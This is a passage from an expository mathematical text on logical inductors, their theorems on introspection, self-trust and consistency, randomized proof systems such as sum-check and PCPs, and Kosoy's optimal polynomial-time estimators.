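To handle the clusters, Garrabrant and colleagues weaken the definition of pseudorandomness. They choose a function f, which may grow very fast, and consider only *patient* weightings, whose total weight between day n and day f(n) never exceeds a fixed constant. If f(n) is large enough, even a cluster of a billion sentences has only limited total weight. This version also lets the frequency vary. If the sentences in odd positions state that a remote digit is a 7 and those in even positions state that a remote digit is even, the frequencies $p_n$ alternate between 0.1 and 0.5. If the $p_n$ show no lasting bias under any patient weighting, the difference between $P_n(\phi_n)$ and $p_n$ tends to 0. So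 if the digits are hard to predict, the price of each day's sentence in the cluster list tends to 50 cents. The $p_n$ may depend on earlier market prices, but a polynomial-time program must be able to write down the formula for them.

### Programs that halt

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually halts. Logical inductors can still develop accurate beliefs about many lists of programs. If an efficient method produces one program and input each day, and every program halts on its input, then the price of "the day's program halts" tends to a dollar. The programs can run for any length of time before halting, because the method only has to write them down. If the theory proves, for each program on the list, that it never halts, the price tends to zero.

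Both results follow from provability induction. The first would be easy to achieve alone, since a market that priced every sentence at a dollar would satisfy it. It is harder to achieve both at once, well before anyone could run the programs or find the proofs.

The theory may also be unable to prove that a program runs forever, in which case non-dogmatism keeps the limiting price of "this program halts" above zero. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a weaker result for a list of programs that never halt. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "the nth program halts within f(n) steps" tends to zero, because running the program for f(n) steps would refute the claim. The inductor can therefore remain unsure whether the nth program ever halts while, for large n, giving almost no probability to it halting within f(n) steps.

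These results don't conflict with Turing's theorem, because they assume a list on which the programs either all halt or all run forever. Someone with a single program who doesn't know whether it halts can't tell which kind of list it belongs on. The result about f(n) steps doesn't help them tell either, since the price also tends to zero for programs that halt after more than f(n) steps.

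## Beliefs about its own beliefs and about its axioms

A logical inductor is a program, so Peano arithmetic can express sentences about its prices, such as "on day 100 the price of Goldbach's conjecture is above 70 cents". The inductor prices these sentences like any others. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the inductor becomes accurate about its current prices, learns to defer to its later ones, and gains a limited kind of trust in its axioms. Some of these results concern the inductor's best guess at an unknown number, so they need a definition of expected value.

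### Expected values of uncertain quantities

A *logically uncertain variable* is a formula that the theory proves is satisfied by exactly one number. One example is the output of a slow program on input 7. Another, if the theory settles the twin prime conjecture, is the number that equals 1 if the conjecture is true and 0 if it is false. These numbers are fixed, but a reasoner with limited time may not know them. For simplicity, the definitions cover only numbers between 0 and 1.

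An obvious way to compute the expected value of such a number X is to divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals, multiply the lower end of each interval by the price of "X lies in this interval", and add up the results. This fails if the inductor hasn't yet learned that X has only one value. With four intervals, it might charge a dollar for each of the four claims. The expected value would then be 0 + 0.25 + 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.5, although X can't exceed 1. Garrabrant and colleagues instead use the prices of claims that X exceeds various thresholds:

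$$E_n(X) = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \frac{1}{n}\, P_n(\text{“}X > i/n\text{”}).$$

Suppose that on day 4 the claims that X exceeds 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4 cost 90, 70, 40 and 20 cents. The expected value is the average of these prices, 0.55. This average lies between 0 and 1 even if the prices are inconsistent with one another. The number of thresholds grows by one each day, so the estimate becomes finer.

These expectations behave much like ordinary ones. $E_n(X)$ converges as n grows, and its limit is the average value of X over all consistent ways of settling every sentence, weighted by $P_\infty$. If the variables $X_n$, $Y_n$ and $Z_n$ form efficiently computable lists and the theory proves for every n that $Z_n$ is the average of $X_n$ and $Y_n$, then the expectation of $Z_n$ on day n approaches the average of the expectations of $X_n$ and $Y_n$ on that day. For a sentence φ, let 1(φ) be the variable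 that equals 1 if φ is true and 0 if φ is false. For any efficiently computable list of sentences $\phi_n$, the expectation of $1(\phi_n)$ on day n approaches the price of $\phi_n$ on that day.

### Accuracy about current prices

Take an efficiently computable list of sentences $\phi_1, \phi_2, \dots$, and let $\psi_n$ be the sentence "the price of $\phi_n$ on day n is between 60 and 80 cents". Running the inductor's program settles whether $\psi_n$ is true, so Peano arithmetic can prove or refute it, but the deductive process may not produce the proof or refutation until long after day n. The inductor has to price both $\phi_n$ and $\psi_n$ on day n.

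The *introspection* theorem guarantees that the inductor learns to do this. For any margins $\delta_n$ that shrink to zero and that a fast program can write out, there are errors $\varepsilon_n$, also shrinking to zero, such that the price of $\psi_n$ is above $1 - \varepsilon_n$ if the price of $\phi_n$ is inside the range by more than $\delta_n$, and below $\varepsilon_n$ if the price of $\phi_n$ is outside the range by more than $\delta_n$. The theorem guarantees nothing when the price of $\phi_n$ is within $\delta_n$ of 60 or 80 cents.

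A trader can enforce this without calculating any prices, because its order is a formula in which the price of $\phi_n$ appears as a variable. It buys a share of $\psi_n$ when the price of $\phi_n$ is well inside the range and reduces its order smoothly to zero as that price nears either end. Every share it buys is eventually worth a dollar. If these shares kept costing 90 cents or less, the trader could exploit the market by waiting for each payout, like the patient trader described earlier.

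The inductor's day-$n$ expectation of "the price of $\phi_n$ on day $n$" also approaches that price as $n$ grows. Applying the theorem repeatedly extends this to expectations of expectations, up to any fixed number of levels. In 1962, the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka proposed that someone who knows something should also know that they know it. Garrabrant and colleagues aren't sure that this principle is desirable, since people may have implicit knowledge, and it isn't clear where the levels should stop. As with their other results about lists, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the inductor is right about any particular price on any particular day.

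### A sentence that is true when its price is low

The earlier sentence χ, which is true exactly when its price is below 50 cents, can be generalized to any day and any threshold. For a fixed number p between 0 and 1, let $\chi_n$ be equivalent to "the price of $\chi_n$ on day n is below p". This sentence is related to the liar sentence, "this sentence is false". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price $P_n(\chi_n)$ tends to p as n grows.

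Suppose p is 0.8. If the price of $\chi_n$ were 75 cents on infinitely many days, the sentence would be true on each of them, so a share would be worth a dollar and a buyer would gain 25 cents. If the price were 85 cents on infinitely many days, the sentence would be false on those days and a seller would gain 85 cents a share. In both cases a trader could recognize the opportunity from the price alone and exploit the market by waiting for each result before trading again. The same argument applies to any fixed distance from 80 cents, so the price must approach 80 cents.

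Near 80 cents, a trader could still profit in principle by buying just below that price, for a gain of about 20 cents, or selling at or just above it, for a gain of about 80 cents. But traders' orders must vary continuously with the price, so no trader can switch abruptly from buying to selling. A trader can use a steeper formula to distinguish prices that are closer together, but the market can then set a price even closer to 80 cents.

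The result also doesn't contradict the introspection theorem, because $\chi_n$ is a claim about whether a price is below 80 cents, and that price is too close to 80 cents for the theorem to apply.

The price can't always fall on the same side of 80 cents. If it were always slightly below, every $\chi_n$ would be true, and a trader could make about 20 cents a share by buying every day. By the earlier theorem on average bias, the running fraction of true sentences comes arbitrarily close to 80 percent infinitely often. If we count only days far enough apart for a trader to learn each result before the next, the fraction converges to 80 percent. So the inductor's probability for $\chi_n$ is reasonable even though its own price determines whether $\chi_n$ is true. Once the deductive process has worked out the day-n price, the price of $\chi_n$ moves to zero or a dollar.

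Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a person whose friend has a very precise brain scanner. The friend asks how likely it is that, at ten o'clock tomorrow, the person will assign this same claim a probability below 80 percent. If the person becomes confident that the claim is true, they have a reason to doubt it, and if they become confident that it is false, they have a reason to believe it. The only stable probability is one so close to 80 percent that the person can't tell whether the scanner will show it to be above or below.

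### No predictable change

In ordinary probability theory, today's probability of a claim equals the average of its probabilities after each possible observation, weighted by how likely each observation is. A logical inductor comes to obey a similar rule about its own future prices, even though it changes them through further computation as well as in response to new proofs.

To express "later", Garrabrant and colleagues use a *deferral function* f, which assigns to each day n a later day f(n). A program must be able to compute f(n) in time polynomial in f(n), so that by day f(n) a trader has time to work out that the day has come. For any efficiently computable lists of variables $X_n$ and sentences $\phi_n$,

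$$E_n(X_n) - E_n(\text{“}E_{f(n)}(X_n)\text{”}) \to 0,$$

$$P_n(\phi_n) - E_n(\text{“}P_{f(n)}(\phi_n)\text{”}) \to 0.$$

If the inductor assigns equal probability to the price of $\phi_n$ being 30 or 90 cents on day f(n), its price today should be about 60 cents. The price of a claim about a remote digit of pi may still go from 10 cents today to zero or a dollar later, but the inductor's current expectation of that later price should be about 10 cents. Researchers who study heuristic estimators similarly require that an estimator's errors not be predictable.

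This holds because an expectation is an average of prices, so a trader can buy it as a bundle of shares. On day f(n), by introspection, the bundle for "the price of $\phi_n$ on day f(n)" costs almost exactly as much as a share of $\phi_n$. If the two costs differed by 10 cents on day n, a trader could buy the cheaper one and sell the other, then reverse both trades on day f(n) and keep nearly all of the 10 cents.

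### Deferring to later prices

The inductor could expect no change on average and still distrust particular later prices. For example, it might expect to become 95 percent sure of some sentence while thinking that this confidence would be a mistake. The *self-trust* theorem limits such distrust. For any efficiently computable list of sentences $\phi_n$,

$$E_n\bigl(\text{“}1(\phi_n)\cdot \mathrm{Ind}_{\delta_n}(P_{f(n)}(\phi_n) > p_n)\text{”}\bigr) \;\gtrsim\; p_n \cdot E_n\bigl(\text{“}\mathrm{Ind}_{\delta_n}(P_{f(n)}(\phi_n) > p_n)\text{”}\bigr).$$

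The factor $1(\phi_n)$ is 1 if the sentence $\phi_n$ is true and 0 if it is false. $P_{f(n)}(\phi_n)$ is the later price, and $p_n$ is a threshold such as 0.95, which may depend on market prices. The factor Ind is a soft test of whether the later price exceeds the threshold. It is 0 up to $p_n$, rises linearly to 1 at $p_n + \delta_n$, and stays at 1 above that. With a threshold of 0.95 and a $\delta_n$ of 0.01, a later price of 0.953 gives 0.3. The symbol ≳ means that the left side is at least the right side, apart from an error that tends to zero.

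If the test were sharp, the left side would be the probability that $\phi_n$ is true and its later price is above the threshold. The right side would be $p_n$ times the probability that the later price is above the threshold. Suppose the inductor gives a 20 percent chance to a later price above 95 cents. It must then give at least about a 19 percent chance to the price rising that high and $\phi_n$ being true. Dividing 19 by 20 gives 95 percent, so the inductor's current probability for $\phi_n$, conditional on the later price being above 95 cents, is at least about 95 percent.

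The division is valid only if the chance of a high later price doesn't tend to zero. If that chance is 0.1 percent and the error in the inequality is 0.2 percent, the theorem gives no useful bound. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the result as trust that holds even if the inductor currently thinks the sentence unlikely, but this is true only under the same condition.

The proof first considers day f(n), when traders can use the price $P_{f(n)}(\phi_n)$ directly in their formulas. The soft test is positive only if that price exceeds $p_n$, so the inequality holds on day f(n) up to a vanishing error. By the preemptive learning theorem, this must already hold by day n.

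With a sharp test, the theorem would be false. Let $\phi_n$ be equivalent to "the price of $\phi_n$ on day f(n) is below 50 cents". If the later price is 50 cents or more, $\phi_n$ is false, so an inductor that supposes such a price should give $\phi_n$ a probability near 0, not 0.5. The soft test allows for such cases. The later price will be very close to 50 cents, so with a threshold of 0.49 and a $\delta_n$ of 0.005, the test gives 1. The left side is then about 0.5 and the right side about 0.49. With a threshold of exactly 0.5, $\phi_n$ is false whenever the test is above zero, so the left side is 0 and the theorem requires the right side to tend to zero too.

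### Gödel and Löb

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent. *Löb's theorem*, published in 1955, is more general. It implies that Peano arithmetic can prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true" only if it can prove φ itself. Gödel's result follows when φ is 1+1=3, because "1+1=3 is not provable" amounts to consistency.

Löb's proof uses a sentence L equivalent to "if L is provable, then φ". Suppose L has a proof. Peano arithmetic can check that proof, so it also proves "L is provable", and from this and L it proves φ. By the assumption of the theorem, φ is then true. Peano arithmetic can carry out this reasoning, so it proves "if L is provable, then φ". This is equivalent to L, so L is provable, and therefore so is φ. A theory that proved "if φ is provable, then φ" for every sentence φ would therefore prove every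 sentence, including 1+1=3.

Self-trust looks similar, because it leads from "I will be very confident of φ" to "φ is very likely", but it doesn't cause the same collapse. If we replace "L is provable" in Löb's sentence with "the price of L on day n is at least p" and let φ be 1+1=3, we get "if the price of L on day n is at least p, then 1+1=3". Since 1+1=3 is false, this is equivalent to "the price of L on day n is below p", which is the paradoxical sentence $\chi_n$. A proof of L either exists or doesn't, but a price can stay so close to p that no efficient trader can tell which side it is on. The inductor also trusts its later prices only approximately and only in the limit, and it never adds this trust to its axioms.

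Löb's theorem still restricts what a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic can believe about proofs. If Peano arithmetic doesn't prove φ, it doesn't prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true" either. By non-dogmatism, the inductor's limiting probability for that implication is then below 1.

### Believing that the axioms are consistent

For a number m, let Con(m) be the sentence "no proof of a contradiction from Peano arithmetic has m or fewer symbols". A program can check this by going through every string of up to m symbols. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it therefore proves Con(m) for each particular m, but it can't prove that Con(m) holds for every m.

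For any computable function f, such as the Ackermann function Ack(n,n), a fast program can write down Con(f(n)) because the sentence contains a formula for f(n), not the number itself. These sentences form an efficiently computable list of theorems, so by provability induction the price of Con(f(n)) on day n tends to a dollar. The inductor comes to believe that no proof of these lengths reaches a contradiction, long before anyone could search through all such proofs.

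This doesn't prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent, because the argument assumes it. Even if Peano arithmetic is consistent, the inductor doesn't become certain of the general claim "for every m, Con(m)". Peano arithmetic can't prove this claim, so non-dogmatism keeps the claim's limiting price below a dollar. The claim fails in some structures with non-standard numbers, where one of the extra elements counts as a proof of a contradiction.

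The same argument applies to other theories. If ZFC set theory is consistent, a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic comes to believe that ZFC yields no contradiction within f(n) symbols. Although ZFC is stronger than Peano arithmetic and can prove it consistent, Peano arithmetic can still verify each of these claims by a finite check, because each claim covers only proofs of limited length.

Garrabrant and colleagues call these results unimpressive on their own, since a program that treated every theory as consistent until it found a contradiction would also satisfy them. It would treat many inconsistent theories as consistent for a very long time. A logical inductor does better if a fast program can list inconsistent theories, one a day. Its price for "the day's theory is inconsistent" then tends to a dollar, even if the shortest contradictions are far too long to find by that day.

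### Accepting proofs from a stronger theory

These results suggest that a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic might also learn to accept what ZFC proves. One argument for this concerns *bounded* sentences, in which every "for all" and "there is" covers only numbers up to a stated limit. A program can decide any bounded sentence by checking finitely many cases, so Peano arithmetic proves or refutes each one.

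A program can search for n steps through all strings, shortest first, for ZFC proofs of bounded sentences. It then prints $\phi_n$, the last bounded sentence it found a proof of, or 0=0 if it found none. If ZFC is consistent, every $\phi_n$ is true, because ZFC could also prove the negation of a false $\phi_n$ by a finite check. Peano arithmetic can carry out the same check, so it proves every $\phi_n$. The sequence is efficiently computable, so the price of $\phi_n$ on day n tends to a dollar. Because the search goes through all shorter strings first, it reaches a proof of m symbols on a day roughly exponential in m.

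A sentence can have a far shorter proof in ZFC than in Peano arithmetic. Take a sentence equivalent to "Peano arithmetic has no proof of this sentence with fewer than K symbols", where K is an enormous number with a short description. Peano arithmetic can prove it by checking every string of fewer than K symbols. But any proof in Peano arithmetic must have at least K symbols, because a shorter one would make the sentence false, and Peano arithmetic doesn't prove false sentences of this kind. ZFC can prove this fact about Peano arithmetic, which gives it a short proof of the sentence.

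The argument follows from the published theorems if one reads its conclusion as a statement about the whole list. Provability induction covers the price on day n, and persistence of knowledge covers the days after it. For any margin, such as one cent, there is a day N after which the inductor prices each bounded sentence within that margin of a dollar from the day the search finds its ZFC proof. But the theorems don't provide a way to compute N, so someone who gives the inductor one sentence and its ZFC proof can't tell whether day N has passed. The guarantee may not cover that sentence until its proof in Peano arithmetic arrives.

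Someone who accepts Peano arithmetic but doubts ZFC could object that the argument assumes ZFC is consistent. The inductor comes to accept bounded sentences proved in any consistent theory, without first having to identify which theories are consistent. But this won't persuade the doubter, because the theorem guarantees nothing about the list if ZFC is inconsistent. ZFC also has no special status for the inductor, which would come to trust any fast program that printed only true bounded sentences just as much.

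A defender can also point out that bounded sentences cover much of everyday mathematics. "For all x and y, x + y = y + x" isn't bounded, but people apply it to particular numbers, and each such case is bounded. The argument doesn't extend to general statements that Peano arithmetic can't prove. For example, ZFC proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent, but an inductor over Peano arithmetic gives that sentence a limiting price below a dollar.

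## Proofs and estimates that use randomness

The theorems about logical inductors concern long-run behaviour, so nobody can use them to decide how far to trust a single answer on a given day. Computer scientists have randomised methods that put a known limit on the chance of error for each claim they test. These methods can quickly test some claims that would take an enormous calculation to settle with certainty.

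### Testing whether two polynomials are identical

One way to check whether two algebraic expressions are equal for all values of their variables is to multiply both out, but this can take far too long. The product (x₁ + x₂)(x₃ + x₄)… with 50 brackets has about $10^{15}$ terms when multiplied out, although a computer can evaluate it instantly for given numbers. A quicker test is to choose random values for the variables and calculate both expressions. If the results differ, the chosen values prove that the expressions are not always equal. If the results match, the expressions are always equal unless, by bad luck, the test picked values where two different expressions agree.

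For polynomials in one variable, it is easy to limit the chance of missing a difference. If two different polynomials have degree at most 100, subtracting one from the other gives a nonzero polynomial of degree at most 100, which is zero for at most 100 values. The two polynomials therefore agree at no more than 100 values. A tester who compares them at a value chosen at random from 10,000 has at most a 1 percent chance of missing the difference, and the chance that three independent tests all miss it is at most one in a million.

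The *Schwartz–Zippel lemma*, which several people discovered independently around 1980, extends this bound to any number of variables. If the degree is at most d and the tester draws each variable's value from the same s numbers, one test misses a difference with probability at most d/s.

With one variable, the tester doesn't need randomness. A nonzero polynomial of degree at most 100 has at most 100 zeros, so agreement at 101 different values proves that two such polynomials are equal. With 20 variables, each raised to powers of up to 100, the same method needs a grid of about $10^{40}$ points. No known method without randomness is fast for all such expressions.

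The random test works because different polynomials of low degree have different values almost everywhere. Sampling is less informative when the exceptions can be rare. A *Monte Carlo estimate* is an estimate of an average from randomly chosen cases. For example, suppose a program takes 100 bits as input and answers yes or no. Running it on 10,000 random inputs is enough to estimate the share of yes answers to within two percentage points more than 99.9 percent of the time, even though there are $2^{100}$ possible inputs. But this sample almost certainly can't distinguish a program that never answers yes from one that does so for a single input. A checker can establish that the program never answers yes by questioning someone with far more computing power.

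### Interactive proofs

In an *interactive proof*, a *verifier* with limited time checks a claim by questioning an untrusted *prover* with unlimited computing power. Goldreich's *Probabilistic Proof Systems* (2008) defines such a system by two conditions. *Completeness* means that if the claim is true, some prover can make the verifier accept every time. *Soundness* means that if the claim is false, the verifier rejects with probability at least 1/2, whatever the prover does. Twenty independent repetitions reduce the chance of accepting a false claim to less than one in a million.

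One example is an interactive proof that two networks of points and lines are different, rather than the same network with different labels. Listing which point corresponds to which is enough to prove that two networks are the same, but proving that they are different might require ruling out every possible correspondence, and nobody knows a short written proof that works in general. In the interactive proof, the verifier secretly picks one of the two networks at random, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it was. A powerful prover can always tell if the networks are different, but if they are the same, the shuffled copy contains no information about the verifier's choice, so the prover is right only half the time.

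The verifier's questions must be unpredictable. Otherwise, as Goldreich explains, the prover could write out the whole conversation in advance as an ordinary proof. The small chance of error is also essential, because if a verifier could never accept a false claim, every true claim of that kind would have an ordinary proof that is short and quick to check.

### The sum-check protocol

Interactive proofs can also establish the total of a huge number of terms. The method is called the *sum-check protocol*, and a small example shows how it works. Let

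$$g(x,y) = x^2 + 3xy + 2y.$$

The prover claims that the values of g add up to 9 when x and y are each 0 or 1. This is true, because the four values are 0, 2, 1 and 6. All calculations use remainders after division by a prime, here 1,009, but the numbers below are small enough that this makes no difference.

The prover first adds up the terms over y only, leaving x as a variable, and sends the polynomial

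$$p_1(x) = g(x,0) + g(x,1) = 2x^2 + 3x + 2.$$

The verifier checks that $p_1(0) + p_1(1) = 2 + 7 = 9$, as claimed. It then picks a random number from 0 to 1,008, say 10, and calculates $p_1(10) = 232$. The prover now has to show that g(10,0) + g(10,1) is 232. It sends $p_2(y) = g(10,y) = 100 + 32y$, and the verifier checks that $p_2(0) + p_2(1) = 100 + 132 = 232$. The verifier then picks a random value for y, say 5. It calculates $p_2(5) = 260$ from the prover's polynomial and g(10,5) = 100 + 150 + 10 = 260 from the original formula, and accepts because the two values match.

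Suppose instead that the prover claims a total of 10. The correct polynomial $p_1$ would fail the first check, so the prover must send another, such as $2x^2 + 4x + 2$, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 2 + 8 = 10. At x = 10, this polynomial gives 242 instead of 232, so the prover must defend another false claim. It could send 100 + 42y, which passes the next check because 100 + 142 = 242. But at y = 5 this gives 310, while g(10,5) is 260, so the verifier rejects.

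The verifier accepts the false claim only if a false polynomial matches the true one at the verifier's random value. Two different quadratic polynomials agree at no more than two values, and two different linear ones at no more than one, so the chance of this is at most 2/1,009 + 1/1,009, or about 0.3 percent. The prover must send each polynomial before it learns the verifier's value, because if it knew the verifier would pick 10, it could choose a false polynomial that is correct at 10.

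With two variables, the verifier could have added up the four terms itself. With 100 variables there are $2^{100}$ terms, and the prover may still have an enormous amount of work to do, but the protocol takes only 100 rounds and the verifier evaluates the original formula once. If no variable appears to more than the third power and the prime is about a trillion, a cheating prover succeeds with probability at most about three in ten billion.

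This protocol can also prove that a logical formula has no solution. Goldreich replaces true by 1, false by 0, "not x" by 1 − x, "or" by addition and "and" by multiplication. For example, "(x or y) and not x" becomes (x + y)(1 − x), which is 1 when x is false and y is true, and 0 in the other three cases. For any formula made of "or" clauses joined by "and", the total over all cases is zero exactly when no case makes the formula true. The prime must be larger than the largest possible total, so that a positive total can't leave a remainder of zero. The protocol can therefore convince the verifier that none of $2^{100}$ cases is a solution, which the Monte Carlo estimate could not show.

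Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan developed this technique. Adi Shamir used it to prove that the questions with interactive proofs are exactly those a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most complexity theorists believe that many of these questions have no short written proofs.

### Proofs that can be checked by reading a few bits

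If an ordinary proof of 10,000 lines contains a single mistake, someone who checks three random lines has only a 0.03 percent chance of finding it. In a *probabilistically checkable proof*, the author writes the proof in a highly redundant form, and the verifier reads only a few randomly chosen bits. The verifier always accepts a correct proof, and it rejects any supposed proof of a false claim with probability at least 1/2.

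By the *PCP theorem*, every claim that has a short, quickly checkable proof also has one in this form, and a fast program can convert the first proof into the second. The new proof is longer but still polynomial in length, and the number of bits the verifier reads doesn't depend on that length. Goldreich puts this number at essentially three. Each further halving of the error requires reading a fixed number of additional bits.

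The theorem applies to formal mathematics because a program can quickly check a proof in Peano arithmetic line by line. One could therefore convert a million-line formal proof into a probabilistically checkable one and check it by reading a few dozen bits, with a small chance of error. Unlike in an interactive proof, nobody has to answer the verifier's questions, because the proof is fixed before the verifier tosses any coins. The verifier tosses so few coins that someone with more time could remove all doubt by trying every outcome, but they would have to read every part of the proof that the verifier might look at.

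### What the error rate measures

In all these systems, as in the primality test described earlier, the error rate is a probability over the verifier's coin flips, not the probability that an accepted claim is false.

Suppose a program generates possible identities between polynomials, and only about one in a million is true. A single test with a 1 percent error rate may accept 10,000 of every million false identities, along with the one true identity. In the worst case, an identity that passes has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being true. After three tests, an accepted identity could still be as likely false as true. Six tests reduce the false identities accepted to about one for every million true ones.

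If half of the identities had been true, an identity that passed a single test would have been at least 99 percent likely to be true. The test and its error rate are the same in both cases. Turning an error rate into a degree of belief requires a prior probability for the identity, and standard probability theory allows that prior to be only 0 or 1.

### A test as evidence for a logical inductor

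A logical inductor has prices for identities that nobody has settled, and we can work out how a randomized test would affect them. The argument below is derived from provability induction, the earlier result about lists of theorems, but is not a theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues.

The traders in the definition of a logical inductor don't use randomness, so the derivation uses a fixed pseudorandom source instead, a fast program that produces numbers with no obvious pattern. On day n, another fast program produces two expressions of degree at most n. The test takes values between 1 and 100n from the source, so if the values were truly random, each try would miss a difference at most 1 percent of the time. The test makes one try for each digit of n. Let $\phi_n$ be the sentence "if the test accepts the day's two expressions, they are identical".

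The test is now an ordinary calculation with a definite result, so $\phi_n$ can be proved or refuted in Peano arithmetic by running the test and multiplying out both expressions. If every $\phi_n$ is true, they are all theorems. Since $\phi_n$ is quick to write down, provability induction then implies that its price on day n tends to a dollar, even though multiplying out the expressions might take $2^n$ steps.

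The test is also quick, so a fast program can list the identities that pass, and list 0=0 on days when none passes. If every $\phi_n$ is true, the list again contains only theorems, so the prices of the identities that pass tend to a dollar. The prices of those that fail tend to zero, because a single difference between the two sides disproves an identity.

The derivation assumes that the pseudorandom source never lets a false identity pass. With real coins, there would be at least a 90 percent chance of this, because the expected number of mistakes over all days would be at most 0.1. The nine one-digit days would contribute at most 9 × 1 percent, the 90 two-digit days at most 90 × 0.01 percent, and so on. Finitely many mistakes would also be harmless, because they don't affect a limit. But nobody has proved that the mistakes stop for a fixed source. The number of tries must also keep growing.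 With three tries every day, false identities could keep passing at a rate of about one in a million, and provability induction would not apply.

Some lists violate the assumption. A program with access to the source can look up the numbers $r_1, \dots, r_k$ that the test will use on day n and output the claim that the polynomial $(x - r_1)(x - r_2)\cdots(x - r_k)$ is always zero. The claim is false, but it passes every try. On such a list, each $\phi_n$ is refutable and its price tends to zero, so the inductor learns that passing the test is not evidence there. Its prices come to depend on where the identities come from, which the test's error rate does not account for.

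The substitution doesn't work in general for the sum-check protocol, because a prover who knows the source can predict the verifier's questions. Probabilistically checkable proofs have the same weakness, because someone who knows the source can predict which bits the verifier will read, and can then write a false proof that passes. But if a fast program can write out the proofs, the inductor doesn't need to rely on a few bits. Another fast program can check the proofs in full and list only the claims whose proofs are correct, so provability induction already applies to those claims. Reading only a few bits would save time, but any polynomial running time is fast enough for the logical induction criterion.

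Letting traders toss real coins might not make much difference either. Many complexity theorists conjecture that if a randomized algorithm can answer a yes-or-no question in polynomial time with a small chance of error, then a deterministic algorithm can also answer it in polynomial time.

### Probability over the questions

A randomized test applies random choices to a fixed question, but the question itself can also be random. Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, introduces this approach with a bet on a licence plate. A car passes with the number 7614829, and a friend offers you odds of 10 to 1 against the number being prime. About one in 16 numbers of this size is prime. This number isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which raises the chance by a factor of 2 × 3/2 × 5/4. Kosoy arrives at about 22 percent, or nearly 24 without intermediate rounding. At these odds, the bet is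 worth taking if the chance is above 9 percent. The number is 271 × 28,099, so you would have lost, but the bet was still reasonable.

The definition starts with a question for every string of bits x, whose answer f(x) is 1 for yes and 0 for no. For each size k there is also a probability distribution $D_k$, which determines how likely each question is to come up. An *estimator* P is a polynomial-time program that outputs a number for each question. It is *optimal* if for every other polynomial-time program Q,

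$$E_{x\sim D_k}\bigl[(P(x)-f(x))^2\bigr] \;\le\; E_{x\sim D_k}\bigl[(Q(x)-f(x))^2\bigr] + \varepsilon(k),$$

where the error ε(k) is negligible. In the basic version, this means that it shrinks faster than 1/k, 1/k² and every other such power.

An estimator minimizes its expected squared error by reporting its actual probabilities. Suppose that no fast program can distinguish between the questions in some group, and that 30 percent of the answers are yes. An estimator that outputs 0.3 for all of them has an average squared error of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. Outputting 0.5 gives an error of 0.25, and every constant output other than 0.3 gives an error above 0.21.

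Kosoy gives an example in which the best estimator provides no information about the answer. A *one-way function* is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The example uses one that gives a different output for every input. A fast program is given the output for a secret string x of 0s and 1s, along with a random selection of positions in x, and must estimate the probability that the number of 1s in those positions is odd. The output determines x, so the answer is fixed. But if the function is one-way, always answering 1/2 is optimal. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, although modern cryptography relies on them.

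### Errors that no fast program can predict

A useful way to recognise an optimal estimator is that its errors are *orthogonal* to every fast program. Let S be any polynomial-time program with outputs between −1 and 1, which may use both the question and P's estimate. Then

$$E_{x\sim D_k}\bigl[(P(x)-f(x))\,S(x)\bigr] \approx 0.$$

To see why, let c be the value of this average and suppose that it isn't close to zero. Then S contains information about P's mistakes, and one can improve P by subtracting c·S from it. The average squared error changes by

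$$-2c^2 + c^2\,E[S^2] \;\le\; -c^2.$$

If c were 0.1, for example, the new program would reduce the error by at least 0.01. An optimal estimator's error can be reduced by at most ε, so c can't be larger than the square root of ε. Kosoy also proves the converse, that an estimator with orthogonal errors is optimal. The term "orthogonal" comes from geometry, where the line from a point to the nearest point on a plane is perpendicular to the plane.

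Calibration follows if S outputs 1 when P's estimate is between 70 and 80 percent and 0 otherwise. The average error on those questions must then be close to zero, so about 70 to 80 percent of their answers are yes. This holds only if such estimates are common enough, because errors on a tiny share of the questions hardly affect the overall average.

Optimal estimators also obey versions of the usual probability laws. If properties A and B never occur together, the sum of their estimators is an optimal estimator for "A or B". Dividing the estimator for "A and B" by the estimator for B gives a conditional probability for A given B, as long as B isn't too rare. If A and B are independent in a suitable sense, their estimators can be multiplied.

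### When optimal estimators exist

Proving that a particular estimator is optimal is often hard because it requires showing that no fast program does better. Kosoy proves two general existence theorems using a weaker notion of negligible error. Under this notion, giving a program polynomially more time can reduce its error only by a negligible amount.

The first theorem covers every problem, but it gives the estimator *advice*, a short string that depends on the size of the question and the time available but not on the question itself. The theorem is easy to prove because the advice is just the best program up to a certain length. It is hard to use, however, since computing the advice may be extremely slow or even impossible.

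The second theorem is more practical. It applies if a fast program can generate random questions together with their answers, or with estimates of the answers that are right on average. For instance, it is hard to tell whether a large number is the product of two large primes or three, but it is easy to produce examples with known answers by multiplying primes. The estimator generates many examples, runs every program up to a certain length on them, and uses the program with the smallest squared error on the real question. If the process that generates the examples needs no advice, neither does the estimator.

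Some problems have no optimal estimator without advice. Suppose a problem has only one yes-or-no question of each size. At each size, either the program that always answers "yes" or the one that always answers "no" is exactly right. An optimal estimator must do almost as well as both at every size, so its error must shrink to zero. If no fast program can do this, no optimal estimator exists.

### The difference from logical inductors

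This negative result applies to remote digits of pi. For each k, let the only question be whether digit Ack(k,k) of pi is a 7, where Ack is again the Ackermann function. If no fast program can predict these digits, the problem has no optimal estimator without advice, so the theory can't justify an answer of 10 percent. A logical inductor's price does tend to 10 cents if the digits are pseudorandom. The results differ because a trader's gains and losses accumulate over time. A trader that always bets on "yes" at 10 cents wins about a tenth of the time and makes no profit on average. In Kosoy's definition, by contrast, "always yes" counts as a perfect competitor at each size where it happens to be right.

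Logical inductors also cover a wider range of claims, because they assign probabilities to sentences that the theory can neither prove nor refute. Kosoy doubts that such probabilities are meaningful. A bet on whether 7614829 is prime can be settled in a known amount of time, but a bet that there are no odd perfect numbers might never be settled, since no finite search can confirm it and a proof may not exist.

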